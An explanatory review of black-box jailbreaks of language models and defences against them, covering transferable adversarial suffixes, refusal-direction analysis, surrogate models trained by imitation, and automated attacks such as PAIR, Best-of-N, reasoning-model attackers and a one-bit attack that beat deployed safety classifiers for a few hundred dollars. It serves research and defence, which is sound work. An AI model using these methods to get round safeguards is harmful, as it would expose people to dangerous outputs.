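# Defences against black-box jailbreaks of language models

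## Jailbreaks, attacker access and what a defence may assume

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as working instructions for a weapon. In a black-box jailbreak, the attacker sees only what the model's service sends back. Outsiders usually have only this access to a commercial model, because the companies that sell access keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) on their own servers. Defences range from filters on the incoming prompt to detectors that read the model's internal activity. Early automated attacks on language models used the weights, but by 2026 there was one for which the attacker needed to know only whether the service had blocked each query.

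A language model learns to refuse requests late in its training. The developer first trains it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large amount of text. At that stage, it will continue a request for a poison as readily as a request for a recipe. The developer then trains it on example conversations and on judgements about which of two answers is better. Some of these examples contain dangerous requests, which the preferred answer declines. This training shifts the model's weights until it tends to refuse requests of that kind, without anyone writing an explicit rule.

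A single refusal is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model may answer the same harmful request if asked again. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model from 2023. Their strictest automated judge found no harmful answers when each request was tried once. After 100 tries per request, at an ordinary randomness setting, it found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and an informal reading by hand put the figure at 42%. The exact share matters little, because the model is old and nobody had validated the judge for this use.

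Many developers add safeguards around the model, such as standing instructions or a safety classifier (a separate model or probe that detects and blocks harmful inputs or outputs). A jailbreak has to get past whatever safeguards are in place. It may disguise the request, wrap it in fiction, or spread it over several turns. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across a class of forbidden requests, which makes it much more useful to an attacker than a prompt that works for only one. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the institute's testers have found successful jailbreaks for every model they have tested.

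### Levels of access

| Access | What the attacker has | What the attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | The model itself | Calculate which changes to a prompt make refusal less likely |
| Output scores | The probabilities behind an answer, or a classifier's score | Estimate the same thing by comparing scores |
| Text only | The reply | Read it and revise the prompt |
| One bit | "Blocked" or "allowed" | Learn which side of the line a query fell on |
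| None | Nothing from the target | Build the attack on a surrogate, a stand-in model, and hope that it transfers |

The first row is white-box access. "Black-box" here covers the next three rows, though usage varies. For example, *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies, puts scores in a separate "gray-box" class. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, got past the strongest deployed safeguards with only the access in the one-bit row.

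An attacker who sees less of a model's output usually needs more queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured this in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, using small pixel changes to push an image classifier into a chosen wrong answer. The median attack took 11,550 queries with the full list of scores, 49,624 with only the top label and its score, and about 2.7 million with the label alone. Withholding all the scores made the attack more than two hundred times as long, but the success rate only fell from 99.2% to 90%.

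Whether such an attack is practical can depend on how much the attacker must know about the target, how many queries the attack needs, how much money it costs and how much skill it takes. Ilyas and colleagues quote a commercial image filter that charged $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the attack with full scores would cost about $22 and the label-only attack about $6,500. The label-only attack is a poor way to get one image past a filter, but it might be worth the money if a single success opened up a whole class of forbidden answers.

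The older literature tends to leave out the attacker's skill. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes an attacker by knowledge, constraints and computing effort, which is enough when the attack is an algorithm that anyone can run. Attacks on language models often were not of this kind. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, observed that people still beat automated methods at finding the worst inputs. Expert time therefore has to be counted separately, and it varies enormously. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that it had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. But after an expert has automated or published an attack, the next user may need little besides money and queries.

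### Surrogate attacks on image classifiers

Attacking a model through a stand-in is an older idea than chatbots. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016; final version 2017), Papernot, Jha and colleagues attacked a handwritten-digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers for its customers. They could see only the label it gave each image. They had it label their own images, trained a surrogate model on those labels, and used the surrogate's gradients to make adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause a mistake. The target misclassified 84.24% of them.

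In a second run, the researchers started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad and ended with a training set of 6,400 images. The surrogate trained on them read only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, yet 78.72% of the adversarial examples made on it fooled the target. An attacker can therefore use an inaccurate surrogate, as long as it fails on inputs similar to those that fool the target.

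The same approach worked on models hosted by Amazon and Google after 800 queries each, with misclassification rates of 96.19% and 88.94%. These were again digit recognisers, which the researchers had trained through the companies' services for the purpose, so the result applies to the method and not to any product in use. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) found that adversarial examples also transferred between quite different kinds of model. A decision tree misread 87.42% of the examples made against a logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model. Neural networks misread fewer, between 0.82% and 38.27% of the examples made against other kinds of model. Transfer is also uneven for adversarial suffixes, the meaningless strings that attackers began adding to chatbot requests in 2023.

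The surrogates also exposed a weakness in how people tested defences. Defensive distillation, a defence of the time, stopped the standard white-box attack by flattening the network's gradients, which the attack relied on. But the surrogate trained by Papernot and colleagues had ordinary gradients, and adversarial examples made on it also fooled the defended network. The attacker with less access did better only because the white-box test was incomplete. Someone who holds the weights can also train a surrogate, and a proper white-box evaluation would have included that attack.

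### Kerckhoffs's principle and two kinds of assumption

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out rules for military ciphers. One was that the system should not need to be secret, so that no harm would follow if the enemy captured it. Only the key, which is short and easy to change, has to stay secret. Security researchers have generalised this into Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even when its design is known. Relying on a secret design is called "security by obscurity".

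For a long time, the principle rested more on experience than on proof. Park and Park (2026) gave a theoretical argument for it in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*. In their model, hackers choose which systems to examine, and a closed system takes more effort to examine than an open one. Malicious hackers tend to gain more from a flaw than well-meaning ones do, so they are more willing to make that effort. With enough hackers, a flaw in a closed system is therefore more likely than one in an open system to be found first by someone who will exploit it. Park and Park note that AI companies have used the obscurity argument to justify keeping models secret. Their result applies only partly to jailbreaks, because it assumes that the owner can fix what a well-meaning hacker reports, and blocking one reported jailbreak may leave similar ones working.

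In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concluded that a machine-learning defender cannot reasonably count on keeping the defence algorithm secret, even when attackers have only black-box access. They allow small secrets if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker cannot extract them through queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each query meet both conditions. A language model's weights seem a poor choice of secret, because replacing stolen weights could require another training run, and attackers can get around the secrecy without theft by developing attacks on a surrogate model.

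The claim that a defence makes "no assumptions about the attacker" is weaker than it sounds, because it has two possible meanings and a defence can satisfy one without the other. It may mean that the defence assumes nothing about the attacker's method, so its designers did not build it around any known attack. Or it may mean that the defence assumes nothing about the attacker's knowledge, so it should hold even when the attacker knows exactly how it works.

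*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that inserts punctuation into each prompt before the model reads it, at positions chosen by a search procedure. The defence needs no access to the model's internals. Reš and colleagues tested it and three rival defences on 33 models against 22 types of attack, and it had the best combined score for safety and usefulness in 73.4% of the pairings. But every attack had been prepared for an undefended model, and they claim no robustness against an attacker who knows the rule and optimises against it. Carlini and colleagues regard success against an unaware attacker as a bare minimum, and that seems the right way to read the 73.4%. The defence's breadth is also limited because it relies on jailbreaks being fragile to small changes in spelling and punctuation.

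The reverse case comes from image classifiers. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit recogniser on adversarial examples whose pixels had moved by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacked with its own gradients at that strength, it misclassified only 0.91% of the examples. At a strength of 0.4 the figure was 29.56%. The defence had withstood an attack that used its weights, as long as the attacker stayed within the expected size of change. (They used a single attack algorithm, so even the first figure is no guarantee.)

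Researchers who defend image models can state a limit on the attacker's inputs as a number. Rando and colleagues point out that researchers working on language models almost always let the attacker submit any text, and that there is no agreed way to limit it. Nobody can test a defence against methods that have not been invented yet, but a tester can give capable people the full design and let them invent some. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an influential study of image defences, makes this a requirement by defining an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, with full use of that knowledge. A 2025 test of twelve published defences for language models applied the same standard.

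### Attack success rate and false positive rate

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests for which it gets a harmful answer. Answers are scored using a stated judge, which may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. A request normally counts as a success if any of the permitted tries succeeds.

Suppose a model gives a full answer to a harmful request in 1% of tries and refuses otherwise, and suppose the tries are independent. The chance of at least one answer in K tries is 1 − (1 − 0.01)^K. Here is what a tester with 100 requests would report on average, with nothing about the model changing from row to row:

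| Judge | Tries per request | Requests | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts full answers only | 1 | 100 harmful | 1% |
| Counts full answers only | 90 | 100 harmful | 60% |
| Also mistakes 2% of refusals for answers | 1 | 100 harmful | 3% |
| Also mistakes 2% of refusals for answers | 90 | 100 harmful | 93% |
| Counts full answers only | 1 | 80 harmful, 20 innocuous ones that the model always answers | 21% |

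The fourth row is the nastiest. A judge with a small error rate gets 90 chances per request to make the error.

Published results show that the reported success rate depends on both the scoring method and the number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data. The success rate was 96.0% when they searched the replies for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a model checked for specific and convincing answers. Many of the replies had only translated the request back into English. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a claim that one attack, with a success rate of 89%, beat another, with 31%. The first rate was based on the best of 392 answers to each request, and the second on a single answer.

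They also checked a published set of requests. Of ten "harmful" ones about political activity, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, with seven borderline and two clearly harmless. Comparisons can still mislead when the same judge is used throughout. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example where two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge undercounts on the first system and overcounts on the second.

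A low attack success rate can also mislead. Hong and colleagues found that some models answered a harmful request when it was asked plainly but not after an attack had rewritten it, in some cases because they could not understand the rewritten version. In those cases the low rate reflects limited ability rather than safety, and a more capable model might lose the protection.

These figures mean little for a defence without its false positive rate, the share of harmless requests it blocks. (This is separate from the judge's own errors, shown in the table.) A system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) accordingly lists "non-conservatism" beside attack mitigation among the properties a defence should have. A service with a million harmless requests a day and a false positive rate of 0.5% would block 5,000 of them.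 Most filters have a threshold that the operator can adjust, and a stricter setting misses fewer attacks but blocks more harmless requests. A success rate quoted alone may therefore reflect little more than where the threshold was set.

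## The 2023 adversarial suffixes and why some transfer between models

Surrogate attacks reached commercial chatbots in July 2023. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used open-weight models to make adversarial suffixes. An automated search uses the open model's gradients to find a string that, when added to a request, makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. A model that begins this way usually goes on to answer the request. People often call the attack GCG, after the search method, greedy coordinate gradient.

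The researchers made their suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open models, using 25 harmful requests. They then attached the same suffixes to 388 other harmful requests and sent these to five commercial models whose weights they did not have. The success rates were:

| Model (2023) | Request alone | Better of two suffixes made on Vicuna | Suffix made on Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four suffixes |
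|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The researchers ran PaLM 2 with some randomness, so they tried each prompt on it eight times, but they tried each prompt only once on the GPT and Claude models. PaLM 2's 66.0% attack success rate is therefore not comparable with GPT-4's 46.9%. The suffixes still had an effect on PaLM 2, since the requests alone never succeeded.

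The suffixes' success rates differ most between GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suspected that using Vicuna to make the suffixes contributed a lot to this gap. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so it was partly an imitation of GPT-3.5, and research on image classifiers had already shown that attacks transfer well between a model and its imitation. They suggested testing this by building similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4. They also noticed that Claude's chat interface seemed to filter some prompts before they reached the model. Alternatively, the newer models may have been more robust, as Claude 2 resisted the attacks far better than Claude 1. The evidence for that is weaker for GPT-4, which resisted the suffixes made on Vicuna alone no better than GPT-3.5 did.

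Before publishing, the researchers shared their findings with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and they expected the published examples to stop working. All five models are now obsolete, so the percentages are only of historical interest. The result mattered because an attacker could prepare the attack without access to the target model and then needed only a few queries to carry it out.

### Universal across requests, or across models

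The 2023 suffixes were universal in the sense that one string worked on many different requests. Whether one string also works on many different models is a separate matter, and Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, argued that it does not. ("Trigger" is their word for a suffix.)

One study repeated the 2023 method with three combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models, made three suffixes on each, and tried them on 13 open models. It scored the replies with a safety classifier instead of a list of refusal phrases, and subtracted the success rate without the suffix. The same subtraction would reduce the 34.5% for GPT-4 in the table to 26.5 percentage points. On average, the suffixes did not raise the success rate for Gemma 7B, Llama 2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B.

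Those three models had all gone through preference training, which uses judgements between two answers. Models that had learned only from example conversations were much easier to attack. Meade and colleagues built one such model by training it to imitate Llama 2-7B-Chat. It gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain requests, averaged over five test sets, but the search found effective suffixes for it within a few steps. Refusing plain harmful requests is therefore little evidence that a model will resist suffixes.

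Even closely related models did not reliably share weaknesses. Suffixes made on Llama 2-7B-Chat failed on the 13B version, and vice versa. Suffixes also did poorly on the preference-trained models they were made for, with an average gain of 4 points on Llama 2-13B-Chat and a low, erratic gain on the 7B version. This is hard to reconcile with the 84% success rate that the 2023 study reported on new requests for the 7B model. The change of judge may explain some of the difference. Meade and colleagues also stopped each search after 24 hours, when some had not yet produced a good suffix.

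They regarded their findings as compatible with the earlier ones. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4, which OpenAI might have patched by then. They showed that the 2023 method does not reliably find suffixes that transfer to preference-trained models, though they did not deny that such suffixes could exist.

Together, the two studies suggest that some suffixes transfer very well to some models, but a given suffix will often fail on a given model, so "universal" was too strong a word. The suffixes are still a problem for defenders, because an attacker can try several and needs only one to work. If a developer tests a fixed batch of old suffixes and they all fail, that is only weak evidence that new ones will fail too.

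### The refusal direction

Neither study explained why some suffixes transfer. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) offered an early geometric explanation of why the attacks work, which is that a model represents a meaningless trigger much as it represents the meaningful text the trigger is meant to produce. It left transfer between models as an open problem.

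In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025, since revised), Ball, Hasrati and colleagues collected enough suffixes to study transfer statistically. They used four open models: Vicuna-13B and Llama 2-7B-Chat, both from 2023, and the smaller Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen 2.5-3B, from 2024. On each model, they made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 in total. Most of their analysis concerns transfer from one request to another on the same model, and a smaller part concerns transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen.

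Their measures describe what happens inside the model. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. This list is called an activation, and it can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find the refusal direction, the researchers take the activations at the end of many prompts, all at the same layer, and calculate

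v = (average activation for harmful requests) − (average activation for harmless requests).

The idea comes from Andy Arditi and colleagues, who found in 2024 that adding v to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests and subtracting v suppresses its refusal of harmful ones. The direction therefore has some causal influence on refusal, which a difference between averages alone would not guarantee.

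Let a be the activation for a request on its own and a′ the activation for the same request with a suffix. The inner product a·v comes from multiplying the matching numbers in a and v and adding the results. The projection p(a) = (a·v / ‖v‖²) v is the part of a that lies along the refusal direction v, where ‖v‖ is the length of v.

| Measure | Formula | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | a·v | How strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction |
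| Suffix push | a·v − a′·v | How far the suffix reduces that activation |
| Orthogonal shift | ‖(a′ − p(a′)) − (a − p(a))‖ | How far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions |

A made-up example with two dimensions shows how these work. Suppose harmful requests have an average activation of (5, 6) and harmless ones (2, 2). The refusal direction is then v = (3, 4), which has length 5. A particular request has the activation (4, 7), so its refusal connectivity is 4 × 3 + 7 × 4 = 40. Its projection is 40/25 × (3, 4) = (4.8, 6.4). The remainder, (−0.8, 0.6), is at right angles to v. Here are two suffixes that change the activation in different ways:

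| Prompt | Activation | Inner product with v | Projection | Remainder | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | (4, 7) | 40 | (4.8, 6.4) | (−0.8, 0.6) | – | – |
| With suffix A | (5, 0) | 15 | (1.8, 2.4) | (3.2, −2.4) | 25 | 5 |
| With suffix B | (12, 1) | 40 | (4.8, 6.4) | (7.2, −5.4) | 0 | 10 |

Suffix B moves the activation further overall than suffix A (10 units against about 7), but all of that movement is sideways, so the refusal component is unchanged. If refusal depends mainly on that component, suffix A is more dangerous. A real model has thousands of sideways directions, and the orthogonal shift combines them into one number, so it measures how much else the suffix changed but does not identify which directions changed.

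### Which measures predict transfer

Ball and colleagues tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. A language model judged the replies, and a research assistant who checked 2,000 of its verdicts agreed with 98.65% of them.

The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of success changes with each measure while the others stay fixed. It also accounted for some requests being easy to jailbreak and some suffixes being strong everywhere. In the table, a positive coefficient means that higher values of the measure go with more successes. The last two columns give the chance of success that the fitted coefficients predict for a typical request and suffix, first with every measure at its average and then with the suffix push one standard deviation higher.

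| Model | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift | Chance at average push | Chance at higher push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 | 2.9% | 39% |
| Vicuna-13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 | 0.7% | 19% |
| Llama 2-7B-Chat | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 | 0.06% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 | 0.14% | 0.4% |

Suffix push is the most consistent predictor of success. It has a clear positive effect in all four models and the largest effect in every model except Vicuna, where the request's refusal connectivity matters more. But the same relative increase in push makes success a serious possibility on Qwen and leaves it very unlikely on Llama 3.2. The measures together explain about 69% of the variation in success for Qwen and 19% for Llama 3.2.

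Refusal connectivity alone predicted transfer only for Vicuna, but with the other measures held fixed, it had a significant negative effect in three models. This is probably because suffix push is itself calculated from refusal connectivity. Suppose two suffixes each push by 25. A request that starts at 40 ends at 15, but one that starts at 60 ends at 35 and is still much closer to refusal. Much of the combined result may therefore reflect where the activation ends up.

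The evidence on orthogonal shift is less consistent. Considered alone, it is associated with more transfer in every model. Once the regression includes the other measures, the effect is small, and it is positive for Qwen and Llama 3.2 but negative for Vicuna and Llama 2, so it would be unwise to base a defence on orthogonal shift.

A suffix made for one request is more likely to work on requests with a similar meaning, but the link is weak. Ball and colleagues measured similarity in two ways, using the model's own activations and a separate model that represents the meaning of sentences. Similarity never explained more than 4.8% of the variation in transfer, and for Vicuna it explained almost none. Some suffixes even failed on the request they were made for and succeeded on others. Meade and colleagues had seen something similar in the models trained only on examples, where suffixes carried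 over to quite different subjects, such as hate speech. A suffix found on one subject may therefore be a threat on others too.

Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, the harder of the two models to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama 3.2. For transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the regression results were much the same as before, with suffix push helping and refusal connectivity hindering. From Qwen to Llama 3.2, there were so few successes that no measure had a significant effect. The difference between directions may arise because a suffix strong enough to jailbreak a robust model is more than strong enough for a weaker one, but this is one pair of small models, and Meade and colleagues found that making suffixes on robust models did not help them transfer to other robust models.

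Results from the four models also complicate the idea that preference training is what protects a model. Suffixes transferred between requests most easily on Qwen, which had received preference training, and less easily on Vicuna, which had not. This does not refute Meade and colleagues, who mainly tested a different kind of transfer, but it suggests that the quality or content of preference training matters, and that its presence alone is a poor guide to how well a model is protected.

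### Shared representations

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) investigated whether jailbreaks transfer because models resemble each other. They tested 33 kinds of jailbreak on 313 harmful requests, with ten replies each, on 20 open Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of half a billion to 70 billion parameters. This is a much broader sample than four models and one type of suffix.

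To compare two models, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt they listed the 100 others whose activations were closest to it in each model. The similarity score is the number of neighbour links that the models share, divided by the number of links found in either:

similarity = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|,

where G and G′ are the two sets of links. If the models agree on 50 of every 100 neighbours, the score is 50/150, or about 0.33. The researchers used only harmless prompts so that the score would not depend on how either model refuses.

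They also measured each jailbreak's strength on each model as the average score a judge gave the ten replies for being harmful and useful. A jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models were more similar. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer by this measure, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for jailbreaks to transfer. The relationship between similarity and transfer was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

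This correlation could have another cause, such as shared training data, so Angell and colleagues changed the similarity directly. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless prompts. In one pair, the score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the models agreed on about 59 of every 100 neighbours instead of 44. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then transferred better to the model it had imitated. This is close to the test Zou and colleagues had proposed for Claude and GPT-4, and the result makes their suspicion about Vicuna and GPT-3.5 more plausible.

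This account fits quite well with the one based on refusal directions. If two models represent prompts in similar ways, a suffix that moves the activation away from refusal in one may well do the same in the other. But neither study tested that link, and shared representations cannot fully explain transfer. The similarity score is the same in both directions, and Angell and colleagues averaged transfer over both directions before comparing it with the score. Their analysis therefore cannot explain why suffixes transfer better in one direction than the other between Llama 3.2 and Qwen, which presumably depends on how robust each model is.

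Some evidence from fine-tuned models is harder to explain. *Snare* (2026), which describes a defence against suffix attacks, reports that suffixes transferred much less well between a model and a version of it fine-tuned with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. One would expect two such models to have very similar representations. Perhaps general similarity is enough for jailbreaks that rely on ordinary language, such as role-play, while a string tuned to one set of weights can fail after a small change. That would also fit the finding that Llama 2 suffixes did not transfer between two sizes of the same model.

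### Transfer to frontier models in 2026

Evidence suggests that suffixes from unrelated open models rarely work on recent commercial models, although other jailbreaks transfer somewhat better. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports how often suffixes made on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, worked on other models, counting only cases where the attack had worked on Qwen3-4B. The success rate was between 24% and 30% on the much larger Qwen3-235B, but below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at 1.9% for suffixes made for a single task and 7.7% for those made to work across tasks.

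These attacks were prompt injections, in which an attacker tries to divert an AI agent by hiding instructions in material it reads while doing a job for someone else. The instructions need not include a request the agent was trained to refuse, so the rates are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. Still, transfer was moderate within a model family and low outside it, as the work on similarity would suggest.

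*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) studies attacks made of ordinary conversation. It took 40 that had received the highest harm score on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and replayed them unchanged on closed models. Their average success rates on two Claude models were 16.2% and 6.2%, lower than on the OpenAI and Google models in the same test. Transfer between open models was also partial, and stronger in some directions than in others. These rates describe only the most successful attacks from a longer run, but they are still high enough to matter to a company that serves millions of people, since an attacker can make the same selection.

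The introduction to CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast interview from 24 September 2026, describes the present situation more dramatically. It mentions jailbreaks found on small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". The interview features Matt Fredrikson, who co-wrote the 2023 suffix study and now runs the AI security company Gray Swan. The introduction names no models, dates or success rates, and the phrase would also describe the 2023 work, so it is not good evidence that suffixes still transfer like that.

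The low rates have several possible causes. Recent models may be more robust, or less similar to the open models that attackers use, or their developers may have trained them on published suffixes. The companies may also run filters that outsiders cannot see, which is why Meade and colleagues put little weight on their own results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Training on known suffixes might do little against new ones, and dissimilarity would protect a model only until someone releases a more similar open model.

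### Secret weights as a defence

Keeping a model's weights secret prevents attackers from using its gradients to search for suffixes directly. If the available surrogate models are poor substitutes for the target, the attacker's success rate may be below 2%. But secrecy alone does not stop attackers from developing suffixes on similar open models and using them against the closed one. Its value therefore depends on which similar open models exist, which the closed model's developer only partly controls.

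A developer can weaken its own position by releasing an open model that closely resembles its closed one. Others can also create the resemblance without its help. In the experiments by Angell and colleagues, the imitator saw only answers to harmless prompts, so a company that watches for dangerous requests would have had nothing to notice while the surrogate was in training. The attack itself might then need only a few queries. (They showed this on open models of up to 27 billion parameters, and imitating a frontier model well enough could be much harder.)

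A developer who wants to know how exposed a closed model is to transferred attacks should test it with attacks made on the most similar models available, including one trained to imitate it. Old suffixes from Vicuna are a much weaker test. The developer can measure directly how similar an open model is to its own, while an attacker without the weights has to guess.

Another approach is to make the model less similar to the surrogates. *AnchorRep* (2026) describes a defence that pushes a model's internal representations away from those through which attacks transfer. In one test with suffixes made on Mistral-7B, it reduced the success rate to 0.0% however long the search for the suffix had run. It was equally effective whether or not the suffix came from a request in the same category as the target, but the test used only eight target requests. A harder test for this kind of defence is an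 attacker who trains a new surrogate to imitate the defended model, and so tries to restore the similarity that the defence removed.

Angell and colleagues concluded that safety training alone cannot close the gap and recommended adding separate safety classifiers. Such a classifier need not share the model's weaknesses, and its operator can update it without retraining the model. Even a simple filter for meaningless text can catch many suffixes, regardless of their source. Zou and colleagues were more pessimistic in 2023, pointing out that attackers in image recognition had always managed to defeat the detector and the model together. Because a classifier is also a model, someone can build a surrogate for it, so its operator also has to consider how well attacks made on other models would transfer to it.

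## How much access, money and skill attacks have needed since 2023

An attacker who can query the target directly can use each reply to plan the next attempt, so they don't have to rely on attacks transferring from another model. The automated attacks published since 2023 differ in how much information they need from each reply, and the most recent one needs the least.

PAIR, which Patrick Chao and colleagues published in 2023, replaced the human attacker with a language model. In 2024 Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues used token probabilities, a model's estimates of how likely each possible next word or word piece is. Best-of-N, published later that year by John Hughes and colleagues, relied on a very large number of tries and very little ingenuity. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, had models that reason before they answer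 hold whole conversations with their targets. Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ) is the one-bit attack that Davies and colleagues developed at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Attack | Access | Queries | Cost | Human skill | Target | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (2023) | Text | About 20 per request | Low | Little after setup | Chatbots of 2023 | Often a jailbreak within 20 queries |
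| Score-based (2024) | Token probabilities | Up to thousands per request | Grows with queries | Some adapting to each model | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and several open models | 100% of 50 requests |
| Best-of-N (2024) | Text | Up to 10,000 per request | Grows with queries | Very little | GPT-4o; Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89%; 78% |
| Reasoning models (2026) | Text | 10 messages per conversation | Low | One set of instructions, tuned beforehand | Nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.86% to 90%, depending on the target |
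| BPJ (2026) | One bit | 660,000 in total | $330 | Months of expert development | Classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average score of 68% |
| BPJ (2026) | One bit | 800,000 in total | $210 | Months of expert development | Input classifier guarding GPT-5 | Average score of 75.6% |

The last column mixes two measures. The first four rows give the share of requests that succeeded, while the BPJ rows show how well the answers scored against a checklist of technical details. The query counts are not directly comparable either, because PAIR and Best-of-N start again for each forbidden request, whereas one BPJ search produces a universal jailbreak. At 10,000 tries per request, Best-of-N would reach BPJ's 660,000 queries after 66 requests.

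The targets also became much harder to jailbreak. The models in the first three rows are now obsolete, and none of those attacks was designed to defeat a separate safety classifier.

### Reasoning models as attackers

Hagendorff and colleagues gave four reasoning models written instructions and a harmful goal, then left them to talk to nine target models in ten-turn conversations. They reported an overall success rate of 97.14%, meaning that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one pairing of attacker and target produced an answer with the highest harm score. Each request had 360 chances to succeed, because there were 36 pairings and ten replies in each conversation.

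The results varied widely between targets. Claude 4 Sonnet gave an answer with the highest harm score to 2.86% of the requests, o4-mini to 34.29%, GPT-4o to 61.43% and DeepSeek-V3 to 90%. When the researchers made the same requests directly, even DeepSeek-V3 gave such an answer to only 4.28% of them.

The choice of attacker mattered just as much. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the requests against at least one target, but Qwen3 235B succeeded on only 12.86%, largely because it kept disclosing its tactics to the target. The researchers also tried DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before answering, as the attacker. Only four of the 900 replies it obtained received the maximum harm score, and the researchers concluded that reasoning was essential to the attack. The evidence for this is weak, because they tested only one non-reasoning model, on a subset of the requests. Reasoning is also not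 enough by itself, since Qwen3 235B reasons and still failed on most requests.

Hagendorff and colleagues describe jailbreaking this way as inexpensive and accessible to non-experts. That is plausible for someone who already has the instructions, since the attacking model carries out the rest of the attack. But the researchers developed those instructions through extensive testing, and they did not measure how well a novice would do without them.

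As a simple defence, they also added a fixed reminder to every incoming message, telling the target to refuse if the conversation had been moving towards something harmful. When DeepSeek-R1 attacked with ten of the requests, only five of 900 messages led to an answer with the highest harm score. They did not adapt the attacker's instructions to the reminder or measure how many harmless conversations it would spoil.

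### A one-bit attack on deployed classifiers

The two BPJ targets were Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, both tested in November 2025 on requests about biological weapons and similar misuse. People had spent about 3,700 hours attacking an earlier version of Anthropic's system and found one fully universal jailbreak. Davies and colleagues believe BPJ is the first fully automated attack to find one.

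The attack needed 25,000 to 30,000 queries to defeat a simple classifier, made by prompting the small model GPT-4.1-nano, and more than 20 times as many to defeat the deployed classifiers. A version of Best-of-N that the researchers adapted for comparison failed even against the simple classifier, so making many queries would not have been enough on its own.

Money was hardly an obstacle. The queries cost about 50 cents per thousand against Anthropic's system and 26 cents against OpenAI's.

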